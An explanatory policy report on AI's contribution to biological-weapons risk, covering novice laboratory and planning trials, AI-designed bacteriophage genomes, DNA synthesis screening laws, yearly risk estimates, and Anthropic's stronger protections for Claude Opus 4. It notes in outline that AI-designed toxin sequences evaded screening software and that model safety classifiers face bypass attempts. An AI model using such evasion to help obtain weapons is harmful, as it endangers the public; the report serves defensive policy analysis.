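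The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow progress. Their median forecast after learning the 2025 results was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts are open to doubt because the same people had been far too optimistic about AI in the first trial and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues also note that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' expectations.

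The results only slightly changed the forecasters' view of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, the median rose to 0.7%. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one part of the risk, since a fivefold difference in success rates led to a much smaller increase in their estimates.

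New models come out faster than trials like this can be run. Four leading models came out during the laboratory trial, according to Righetti, who helped to run it and described it in an article published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. Righetti argues that the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost, and proposes a series of trials, perhaps two a year. Companies would keep using quicker benchmark tests for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

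Under this arrangement, a model might for some months be more dangerous than anyone realised. That may be tolerable if the company can tighten its safeguards when the results arrive, but METR's article acknowledges that the approach does not work for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models. For this reason, and because good safeguards take months to build, Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are needed.

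### People who already have training

Neither trial shows how much AI would help a trained biologist. Experts have less to learn, but they can make better use of a model's answers. They can ask precise questions and spot many of the errors, and they already have the practical skills whose absence held the novices back. Hong and colleagues suggest that these advantages may explain why AI sped up trained researchers' work in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs.

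OpenAI's 2024 results seem to show the same pattern, because the experts' scores improved more than the students'. However, OpenAI had given the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so the difference may have come from the model rather than the experts' training. Neither group's gains were large enough to be statistically significant.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. There are fewer experts to recruit, and their time costs more. OpenAI paid them $100 an hour, according to Walsh. Success is also harder to judge. A novice can follow a standard procedure with a known result, but the worry about experts is that AI might help them do something new, for which researchers have no agreed answer to check against. Work close to the abilities that cause concern also needs much stricter oversight.

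AI companies run some trials of their own before releasing models, but these mostly involve written plans. Righetti recommends piloting laboratory studies with experts now, because working out how to do them well will take several attempts.

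## The AI-designed viruses of 2026 and the screening of synthetic DNA

Biological design tools, unlike the chatbots in the novice trials, matter mainly for what skilled people might make with them. In August 2026, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Science* that AI models had written complete virus genomes, some of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but the news drew attention to the step at which a computer design is turned into a living thing, and to who checks designs at that step.

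### The Stanford viruses

The Stanford team designed bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used genome language models, which learn patterns from DNA much as a chatbot learns them from text, and can then write new sequences. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as the first generative design of complete phage genomes. The team's template was ΦX174, a well-known phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has a genome of only a few thousand DNA letters.

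*AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the two models had learned from the genomes of more than two million phages. They generated thousands of candidates, and the team tested about 300 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked. These phages could kill *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. The team hopes that doctors will one day treat drug-resistant infections with a mixture of phages, because bacteria would find it harder to resist several at once.

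Researchers had already used AI to design single proteins. A whole genome is harder to design because its genes interact, and one error can stop the virus from working. Earlier synthetic genomes were modified natural genomes, as the biochemist Juli Peretó points out in *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions.

The viruses' novelty is debatable. They are more than 90% similar to known phages, according to *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* (Pappas, 2026), but Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that they may differ enough to count as new species. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the success. A review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on papers before formal publication, praised the laboratory work in the 2025 draft but objected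 that the team had not compared the models with a baseline. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many working phages a simpler method would have found.

### Why the result does not show that AI can design a human pathogen

The team deliberately left viruses that infect people, other animals or plants out of the training data. The study therefore could not test whether the models can design a human virus, and its results are not evidence either way.

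There are other reasons not to read too much into this work. The phages are among the simplest viruses, and the team started from a working one. Researchers can also quickly test whether a phage kills bacteria. To cause an epidemic, a virus would have to make people ill and spread between them, which is much harder to predict on a computer or check in a laboratory.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thinks the study is less worrying than ordinary chatbots. Most of the designs failed, and the team had to test them one at a time. He also doubts that the success rate will rise sharply, because the supply of genomes to learn from is limited. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) also calls the large amount of manual laboratory work a barrier to making weapons.

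This reassurance depends on the success rate staying low. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives the example of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022 the best methods produced about one working design in a thousand, and by 2025 about half worked. That improvement let small teams do work that had needed large ones. Proteins are much simpler than genomes, so viral design may not improve as fast, but the example shows that a low success rate can be temporary.

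The public health researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, of Johns Hopkins University, published a warning alongside the study. They call the exclusion of human viruses commendable, but argue that others could partly undo it and may be less careful. They say it is unclear how easy this would be, and ask bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization to develop new oversight. Pappas reports that the model is open source, so its developers cannot withdraw it if the exclusion proves very easy to undo.

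Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life, and thinks no one should do so yet without safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict access to the training data most likely to teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, much as governments restrict work on Ebola to certain laboratories. Allison Berke of RAND points out that researchers do not know how training data translate into ability, and that a model trained on a general collection of genomes might be able to generate a dangerous virus that was not in the collection. If so, restricting a few datasets would achieve little.

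Kaelber, who studies how natural viruses jump between species, takes a position between the two camps. Some biologists who have designed synthetic viruses, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, have dismissed the danger, and Kaelber thinks they encourage complacency. Kaelber also thinks that AI tools already outperform experts at some of the work of altering existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing, and that nobody can make a virus without access to the biological supply chain. If this is right, the near-term danger is a modified version of a known virus, and existing knowledge of that virus would help doctors fight it.

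### The National Academies' finding of March 2025

The US National Academies had examined the same question more than a year earlier in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Their committee found that AI design tools could already design toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local because toxins do not spread from person to person. It found that the tools might also help in limited ways to make an existing pathogen more harmful. The committee found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset suitable for training one.

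The committee's finding about viruses now needs qualifying. King and colleagues released the first version of their paper in September 2025, six months after the report. Strictly, they did not design a virus from scratch, since they used a template and the results closely resemble known phages. But the models wrote whole genomes that worked, and there were evidently enough phage genomes to train them. Anyone who read the finding to mean that AI could not yet write a working viral genome would have been wrong within the year.

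The more important part of the finding still stands. The committee was mainly concerned with epidemics, and said that AI models could not accurately predict how a virus causes disease or spreads. The Stanford study did not test whether they could. Researchers also still had to make and test each design, which the committee considered a major obstacle, though it expected automated laboratories to make this easier in time.

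The committee expected its judgements to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should lead to a new assessment. For example, if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself, the government should assess the risk of bioweapons. Sixteen successes in about 300 attempts may not count as predictable, but they are close enough to justify the assessment, because an unnecessary assessment would do little harm compared with missing a real change.

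The committee's advice on data is hard to reconcile with Bloomfield's. The committee regarded data as the best early sign of what AI would soon be able to do, but it also wanted the government to fund large public datasets for training biological models, because these would speed up work on medicines and vaccines. This is compatible with Bloomfield's proposal only if someone can identify the small part of the data that is dangerous, and Berke's point suggests that this will be difficult.

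US rules do little to restrict the design stage. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against high-risk biological research. It covers plans to create or alter a dangerous agent on the basis of computer work, but generally does not prohibit the computer work itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The main exception is work involving a country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The main chance to check a design therefore comes when someone tries to make the DNA.

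### How synthesis screening works

A genome on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity and reason for buying. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

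Screening has an advantage over safeguards on AI models when many developers compete. A DNA company can check every order the same way, whether the design came from a carefully guarded commercial model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. This is why rival AI companies could agree on it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The request was also easy for them to make because most of the cost would fall on another industry, but leaders of American DNA companies signed as well.

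Those companies have their own reason to want a law, because competitors that skip screening avoid its costs and delays and can charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this a free-rider problem, because careful companies pay for screening while the least careful ones determine how well the public is protected. They cite a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide had screening that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without publicising it, and the count does not weight companies by size, so the share of orders screened could be far higher than 10%.

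### The weakness that Microsoft found

Screening can catch only the dangerous sequences that its software recognises. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-designed toxin sequences could get past the software. The researchers had disclosed the problem privately before publication, and patches had largely fixed it. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary source, puts the detection rate after the patches at about 97%.

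The people who found the weakness wanted to fix it, and the companies responded by updating their programs. But the repair was incomplete, and later tests cited by Zakaria and colleagues found that the updated programs still differed in how well they performed. The study also dealt with toxins, which are simpler than viral genomes. A high detection rate for one set of designs may not carry over to designs from a newer model, so the software will need repeated testing.

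The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes comparing orders with databases of known threats as increasingly insufficient. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, runs a programme to spread screening and wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that advances in AI and biology could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They remain optimistic about new methods, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being worthwhile.

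### Who has to screen in late 2026

Some DNA companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, after scientists showed that they could rebuild a virus from synthetic DNA. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Most countries have gone no further than voluntary guidance, and many don't have even that. None of the places compared in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) yet has a national law in force that requires every supplier to screen.

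| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life sciences funding must use suppliers that screen; the policy takes full effect in October 2027 |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill would make screening compulsory, but has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
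| China | No national policy, although large suppliers such as BGI say they screen |
| India | No national policy |

The US requirement is new. In 2024 the Biden administration set a similar condition for federal funding, but relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that condition within 90 days. The White House released the new policy 18 months after the order, on 5 November 2026.

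Under this policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, will write the standards and test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, considers the system workable in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

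The policy's main gap is that it places no duty on companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker or a cult is unlikely to hold a government grant, so the policy protects against them only if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone. Many suppliers probably will, since running two systems is inconvenient, but they are not required to.

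The policy could also weaken over time. A future president can change it without Congress, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary promises to verified screening, but doubts whether NIST will get enough funding to do so much work in so little time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*).

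Congress could close the funding gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding regulations on synthetic DNA. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier and to pass it early in the next Congress. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced state bills.

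A US law would have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to them. They think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The estimate assumes that a rule would cover the whole US market, which none yet does, and that foreign companies would also screen their other customers' orders. Even then, the risk from the other half would remain. Zakaria and colleagues found that many suppliers outside the US and Europe do not oppose screening. Their governments have never asked for it, and small companies may not know where to start, so cheap software and simple checklists might do more to increase screening there than strict standards.

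### The case for layered defences

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, because people can obtain dangerous pathogens without making DNA from scratch. Zakaria and colleagues use the same Swiss cheese comparison as the experts Righetti interviewed, placing screening alongside controls on AI design tools, export licences, oversight within research institutions, and disease surveillance.

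Several imperfect checks can together stop most attempts. If an attacker has to get past three independent checks and each stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight succeeds. If one of those checks stopped three-quarters of attempts instead, only one in sixteen would succeed. In practice the checks are not fully independent, because someone skilled or patient enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next, and a capable AI system might help with several. Adding checks therefore helps less than it would if they were independent, and it helps most when the checks fail for different reasons.

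DNA screening has to recognise a threat before anyone has fallen ill, and an unfamiliar design may defeat it. Detecting and treating disease is therefore valuable, because doctors and public health laboratories can respond to an illness whatever its origin. The UK Health Security Agency leads a programme called mSCAPE, which analyses the genetic material in samples to detect and track emerging pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that the programme was not built to find AI-designed viruses, but its approach suits them because scientists do not need to know in advance exactly what they are looking for.

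Few countries are well prepared to use such warnings. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. If cases of a contagious disease double every four days, an outbreak that officials notice twelve days late will be eight times as large when they start to respond.

The National Academies want the US government to fund AI tools for designing vaccines and drugs. They also want it to set up a partnership with industry that it could activate quickly in an emergency, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Kaelber thinks an attacker using AI would most likely start from a known virus, and therefore considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence. Gronvall also calls for hospital preparedness. These measures would help against natural pandemics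 and laboratory accidents too, so they could be worth funding even if the sceptics are right about AI. Screening costs much less but has a narrower purpose.

Good defences might also discourage attacks, because a state or an organised group has less reason to start an outbreak if it expects a fast response to contain it. This reasoning applies poorly to an attacker who mainly wants attention or disruption, as the sender of the anthrax letters may have done. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises its recommendations for the United States around deterring attacks through good defences, covering prevention, detection, identifying the attacker, response and recovery. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also calls for a layered system, and for it to be in place before anyone has shown that AI-enabled weapons work.

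## From test results to a yearly probability: two estimates

How much a government should spend on defences depends partly on how likely an attack is. Trials with novices cannot establish that likelihood, because laboratory skill is only one part of the risk. In 2025 two studies tried to estimate the risk as a whole. Righetti built a mathematical model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts. The studies are not independent, because Righetti also helped write the survey study and used its answers as evidence for the model. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

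### The GovAI model

The model is a fuller version of the risk equation, limited to lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus. It multiplies six quantities:

*people with the means × share able to make a known virus × share who could also get past practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in that epidemic*

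The first five inputs give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths. Righetti estimates most of the inputs separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The central estimates below are for today and for a future in which AI gives much more help.

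| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus | 20%, rising to 40% with AI | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Of those, able to get past practical obstacles, such as detection by the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

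For all three groups, Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, and the average death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so each has a range. A computer ran the calculation 100,000 times, each time picking values at random from the ranges. The median estimates were that about 89,000 people have the necessary abilities today and that the probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Ninety per cent of the probability estimates fell between 0.02% and 1.4%, a 70-fold range.

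The middle estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year, averaged over a very long time. In almost every year nobody would die, but about once in 670 years an epidemic might kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

### Where the inputs come from

Some inputs rest on good data. The number of people comes mainly from US records of degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and the death toll comes from the history of natural epidemics. The inputs that describe attackers have much weaker support. For each, Righetti collected several rough estimates and chose a value by judgement.

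Righetti estimated the willingness to attack in attempts per million science graduates per year. One method was to consider which people who had sought biological or similar weapons might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could. This suggested about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, or a rate of 0.01. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents gave a rate ten times as high. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Some of these seemed unreasonably high to Righetti, who treated the survey as an upper limit and settled on 0.03.

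The comparisons for practical obstacles were just as loose. Of the known plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 6% injured their target, while 78% of a set of sophisticated heists succeeded. A bioterrorist's success rate could lie almost anywhere between the two.

Righetti also used past terrorist plots to estimate how long would-be attackers keep trying, with studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership as a rough check. Of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. The science graduates who could succeed today are mostly the few who would persist that long. AI would therefore add many more capable people only if it also helped those who give up after a few months.

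### What drives the result

Multiplying the central values in the table shows that people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of today's yearly probability, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model. In the AI scenario, their share of the probability falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%.

That scenario depends on two test results. In the first, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the full laboratory procedure for an influenza virus within three months. In the second, judges give AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 experiment, in which teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. The laboratory trial published in 2026 gave no sign that models from mid-2025 had reached the first threshold.

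If AI reached both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly probability would rise only sevenfold, to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to attack than trained biologists are. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and thinks a risk of this size would justify targeted safeguards, much as governments required seat belts instead of banning cars.

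Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that willingness to attack would double among people without biology doctorates once they knew that AI had improved their chances. No laboratory trial could check this assumption. With the central values, the yearly probability is about 1.1% if willingness doubles and 0.7% if it stays the same.

Increases in skill and willingness have a much larger effect together than separately. If the laboratory success rate of science graduates rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rose to one attempt per million people, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

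In another scenario, AI also helps attackers identify a virus comparable to the one that causes Covid-19. The yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because the epidemics are deadlier. Even without AI, the death toll is sensitive to rare, extreme epidemics. Most of the estimates that Righetti collected put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

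Because the model leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious diseases, Righetti suggests treating the results as a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities.

### The expert survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) took a more direct approach. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%.

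Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The last two groups may worry about this risk more than most biologists do.

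The survey's 0.3% and the model's 0.15% measure different things. The survey counts only epidemics at least ten times as deadly as the model's minimum, which should make its figure lower. But it covers every kind of attacker, and it may also include accidents, as the institute's follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues did.

Williams and colleagues then described 13 hypothetical AI abilities and asked experts how each would change their forecast if AI had it by early 2026. One was matching the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Assuming AI had that ability, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. Some other abilities led to similar increases.

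AI had already met this condition when the study came out in July 2025. Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to compare AI with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the best team. The median respondent had expected this to happen only after 2030.

The experts may now put the risk below 1.5%, because they may have imagined that any AI able to pass the test would be more useful in practice than o3 was. The follow-up survey supports this. Parry and colleagues ran it after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. However, the respondents were not necessarily the same people, and some may not have known about o3's result.

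The survey's 0.4% estimate, which assumes safeguards, comes from a different scenario. Respondents first supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which raised the median expert's estimate to 1.25%. They then supposed that the most advanced models were all closed and protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. With both measures, the estimate fell to 0.4%, reversing almost nine-tenths of the increase.

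This is encouraging, but it assumes that all the leading developers and major economies take part. A single capable open-weight model would break the assumption about developers, and not all the major economies are taking part yet.

### The risk over many years

Small yearly risks add up. If the probability of an epidemic in one year is *p*, the probability of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent, the probability of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The probability of at least one epidemic is therefore:

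1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Estimate | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI model, today | 0.15% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Survey, baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| Survey, major AI help with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| GovAI model, AI reaches both thresholds | 1.05% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Survey, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14% | 26% | 53% |

Over 20 years, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year is the difference between about a 1-in-17 chance and a 1-in-4 chance.

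The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant under competition. As companies release more capable models and their rivals catch up, more people gain access to dangerous help. If the risk were 0.3% a year for ten years and 1.5% for the next ten, the 20-year probability would be about 17%. The risk could also fall if defences improved faster than the tools available to attackers, but competition leaves less time to improve defences.

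The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These estimates cover every kind of AI catastrophe, with no separate figure for biology. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt.

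Competition also makes the yearly risks depend on one another. If one developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, the risk rises in every later year, because nobody can recall the model. In an invented example, there is an even chance of such a release, and the yearly risk is 2.9% if it happens and 0.1% if it does not. The average is still 1.5% a year, but the probability of at least one epidemic in 20 years falls from 26% to 23%, while the probability of two or more rises from 3.6% to 5.7%. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of at least one epidemic and understate the chance of several.

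An attack can also affect the likelihood of attacks in later years. Righetti points out that terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A successful biological attack might inspire others, or it might lead governments to impose controls that make the next one harder.

### How far to trust the estimates

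Such small probabilities are hard to check against experience. Even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of seeing no epidemic in 20 years would be about three in four. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where experts can check their judgements against decades of recorded incidents. In biology, estimates of how much AI helps attackers depend mainly on expert judgement.

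It is unclear how good that judgement is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI ability would actually help an attacker. Its example is a cyberattack, but the difficulty also applies to biology, because few people have expertise in both AI and the threat itself.

Intent is particularly hard to estimate because the public record may miss most of it. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents this century involving ricin, a plant toxin, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over 30 times the publicly known rate. If the public record misses as large a share of the people who intend to cause an epidemic, the model's probability could be too low by a similar factor. Governments may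 have better information, but much of it is secret.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The 15 people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial had a median estimate of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they learned the results. This is a modest reason to favour the lower estimates, though people who are good at predicting a trial may not be good at predicting epidemics.

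Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the GovAI model disagreed too, and some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap. The median expert expected AI that reached both thresholds to raise the yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold estimate. The reviewers read a draft with the original figures before giving their own, so they might have disagreed more if they had not seen those figures.

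Forecasts of AI progress add another source of error. The experts surveyed in the original study expected AI to gain most of the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040, but it matched the top virologists by April 2025. Their baseline for 2028 may therefore assume much weaker AI than will exist by then. Forecasters do not always underestimate progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth.

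Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated its practical help in the laboratory trial. A risk estimate would be too high if it corrected only for the first error and too low if it corrected only for the second.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no yearly probability for a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI's strong test scores with the mixed evidence of real-world uplift. One study found that AI without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for weapons work, while earlier, smaller studies had found little or no effect. The report came out too early to cover the two novice trials of 2026.

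Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is how AI abilities translate into risk, which both 2025 studies try to estimate. Thorough studies are rare, and companies sometimes withhold sensitive results. Most tests also cover one AI tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several. It is therefore unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the danger.

They also report a debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes trained people more efficient. The GovAI model's estimate depends heavily on the answer. If AI doubled the laboratory success rate of people with biology doctorates and helped nobody else, the central values would give a yearly probability of about 0.3%. Even if all of them could succeed, the probability would reach only about 0.6%, because there are so few of them. Both figures assume that experts would only copy known viruses, but some might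 use AI to make something more dangerous.

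## Claude Opus 4 and its successors: adding safeguards while rivals compete

In the GovAI model, most of the risk that AI adds comes from science graduates who could not make a virus without its help. AI companies have written policies with the same people in mind. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to match. One of the policy's capability thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

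### The decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with the stronger protections it had reserved for models past this threshold. The company had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did so much better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests that the company could no longer rule out the need for the protections.

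A low score on most of Anthropic's tests shows that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. That takes harder, slower tests, usually with human participants. If Anthropic had waited for a firm answer, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also wanted practice at running the stronger safeguards before they became essential.

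The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and thought it substantially raised the risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon, although it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic takes a score above 80% on long virology tasks as a sign of dangerous ability, and the model passed that mark on one of two tasks. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern.

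### What the planning trial measured

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, a 1.7-fold improvement. Every participant made at least one critical error.

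Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of five times or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4 fell just below the 2.8 limit, but the groups were too small to make such a narrow result reliable. The company gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both averages. If the internet group's true average were 22% instead of 25%, the improvement would be almost 2.9 times. Anthropic therefore treated the result as too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

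The fivefold level was also a poor measure for this trial, because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

The trial measured the quality of written plans, not whether anyone could get the materials, do the laboratory work or keep going after a failure. Anthropic calls such trials much weaker stand-ins for a real attempt. In the laboratory trial that began the following month, there was no sign that AI helped novices complete all the core tasks.

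The planning trial also did not measure marginal risk, because it compared Opus 4 with the internet rather than with other chatbots. Going by the group averages, someone who already had a model as good as Sonnet 4 would have scored only 1.5 times as high by switching to Opus 4.

### The protections

Anthropic's main addition was a set of safety classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful material. To train them, the company described forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop extended help with a long project, not to block every fact that anyone could look up.

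Slower systems review conversations afterwards. Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, which Anthropic aims to fix within days or weeks. Anthropic can also lift some of the blocks for legitimate work by organisations it has vetted.

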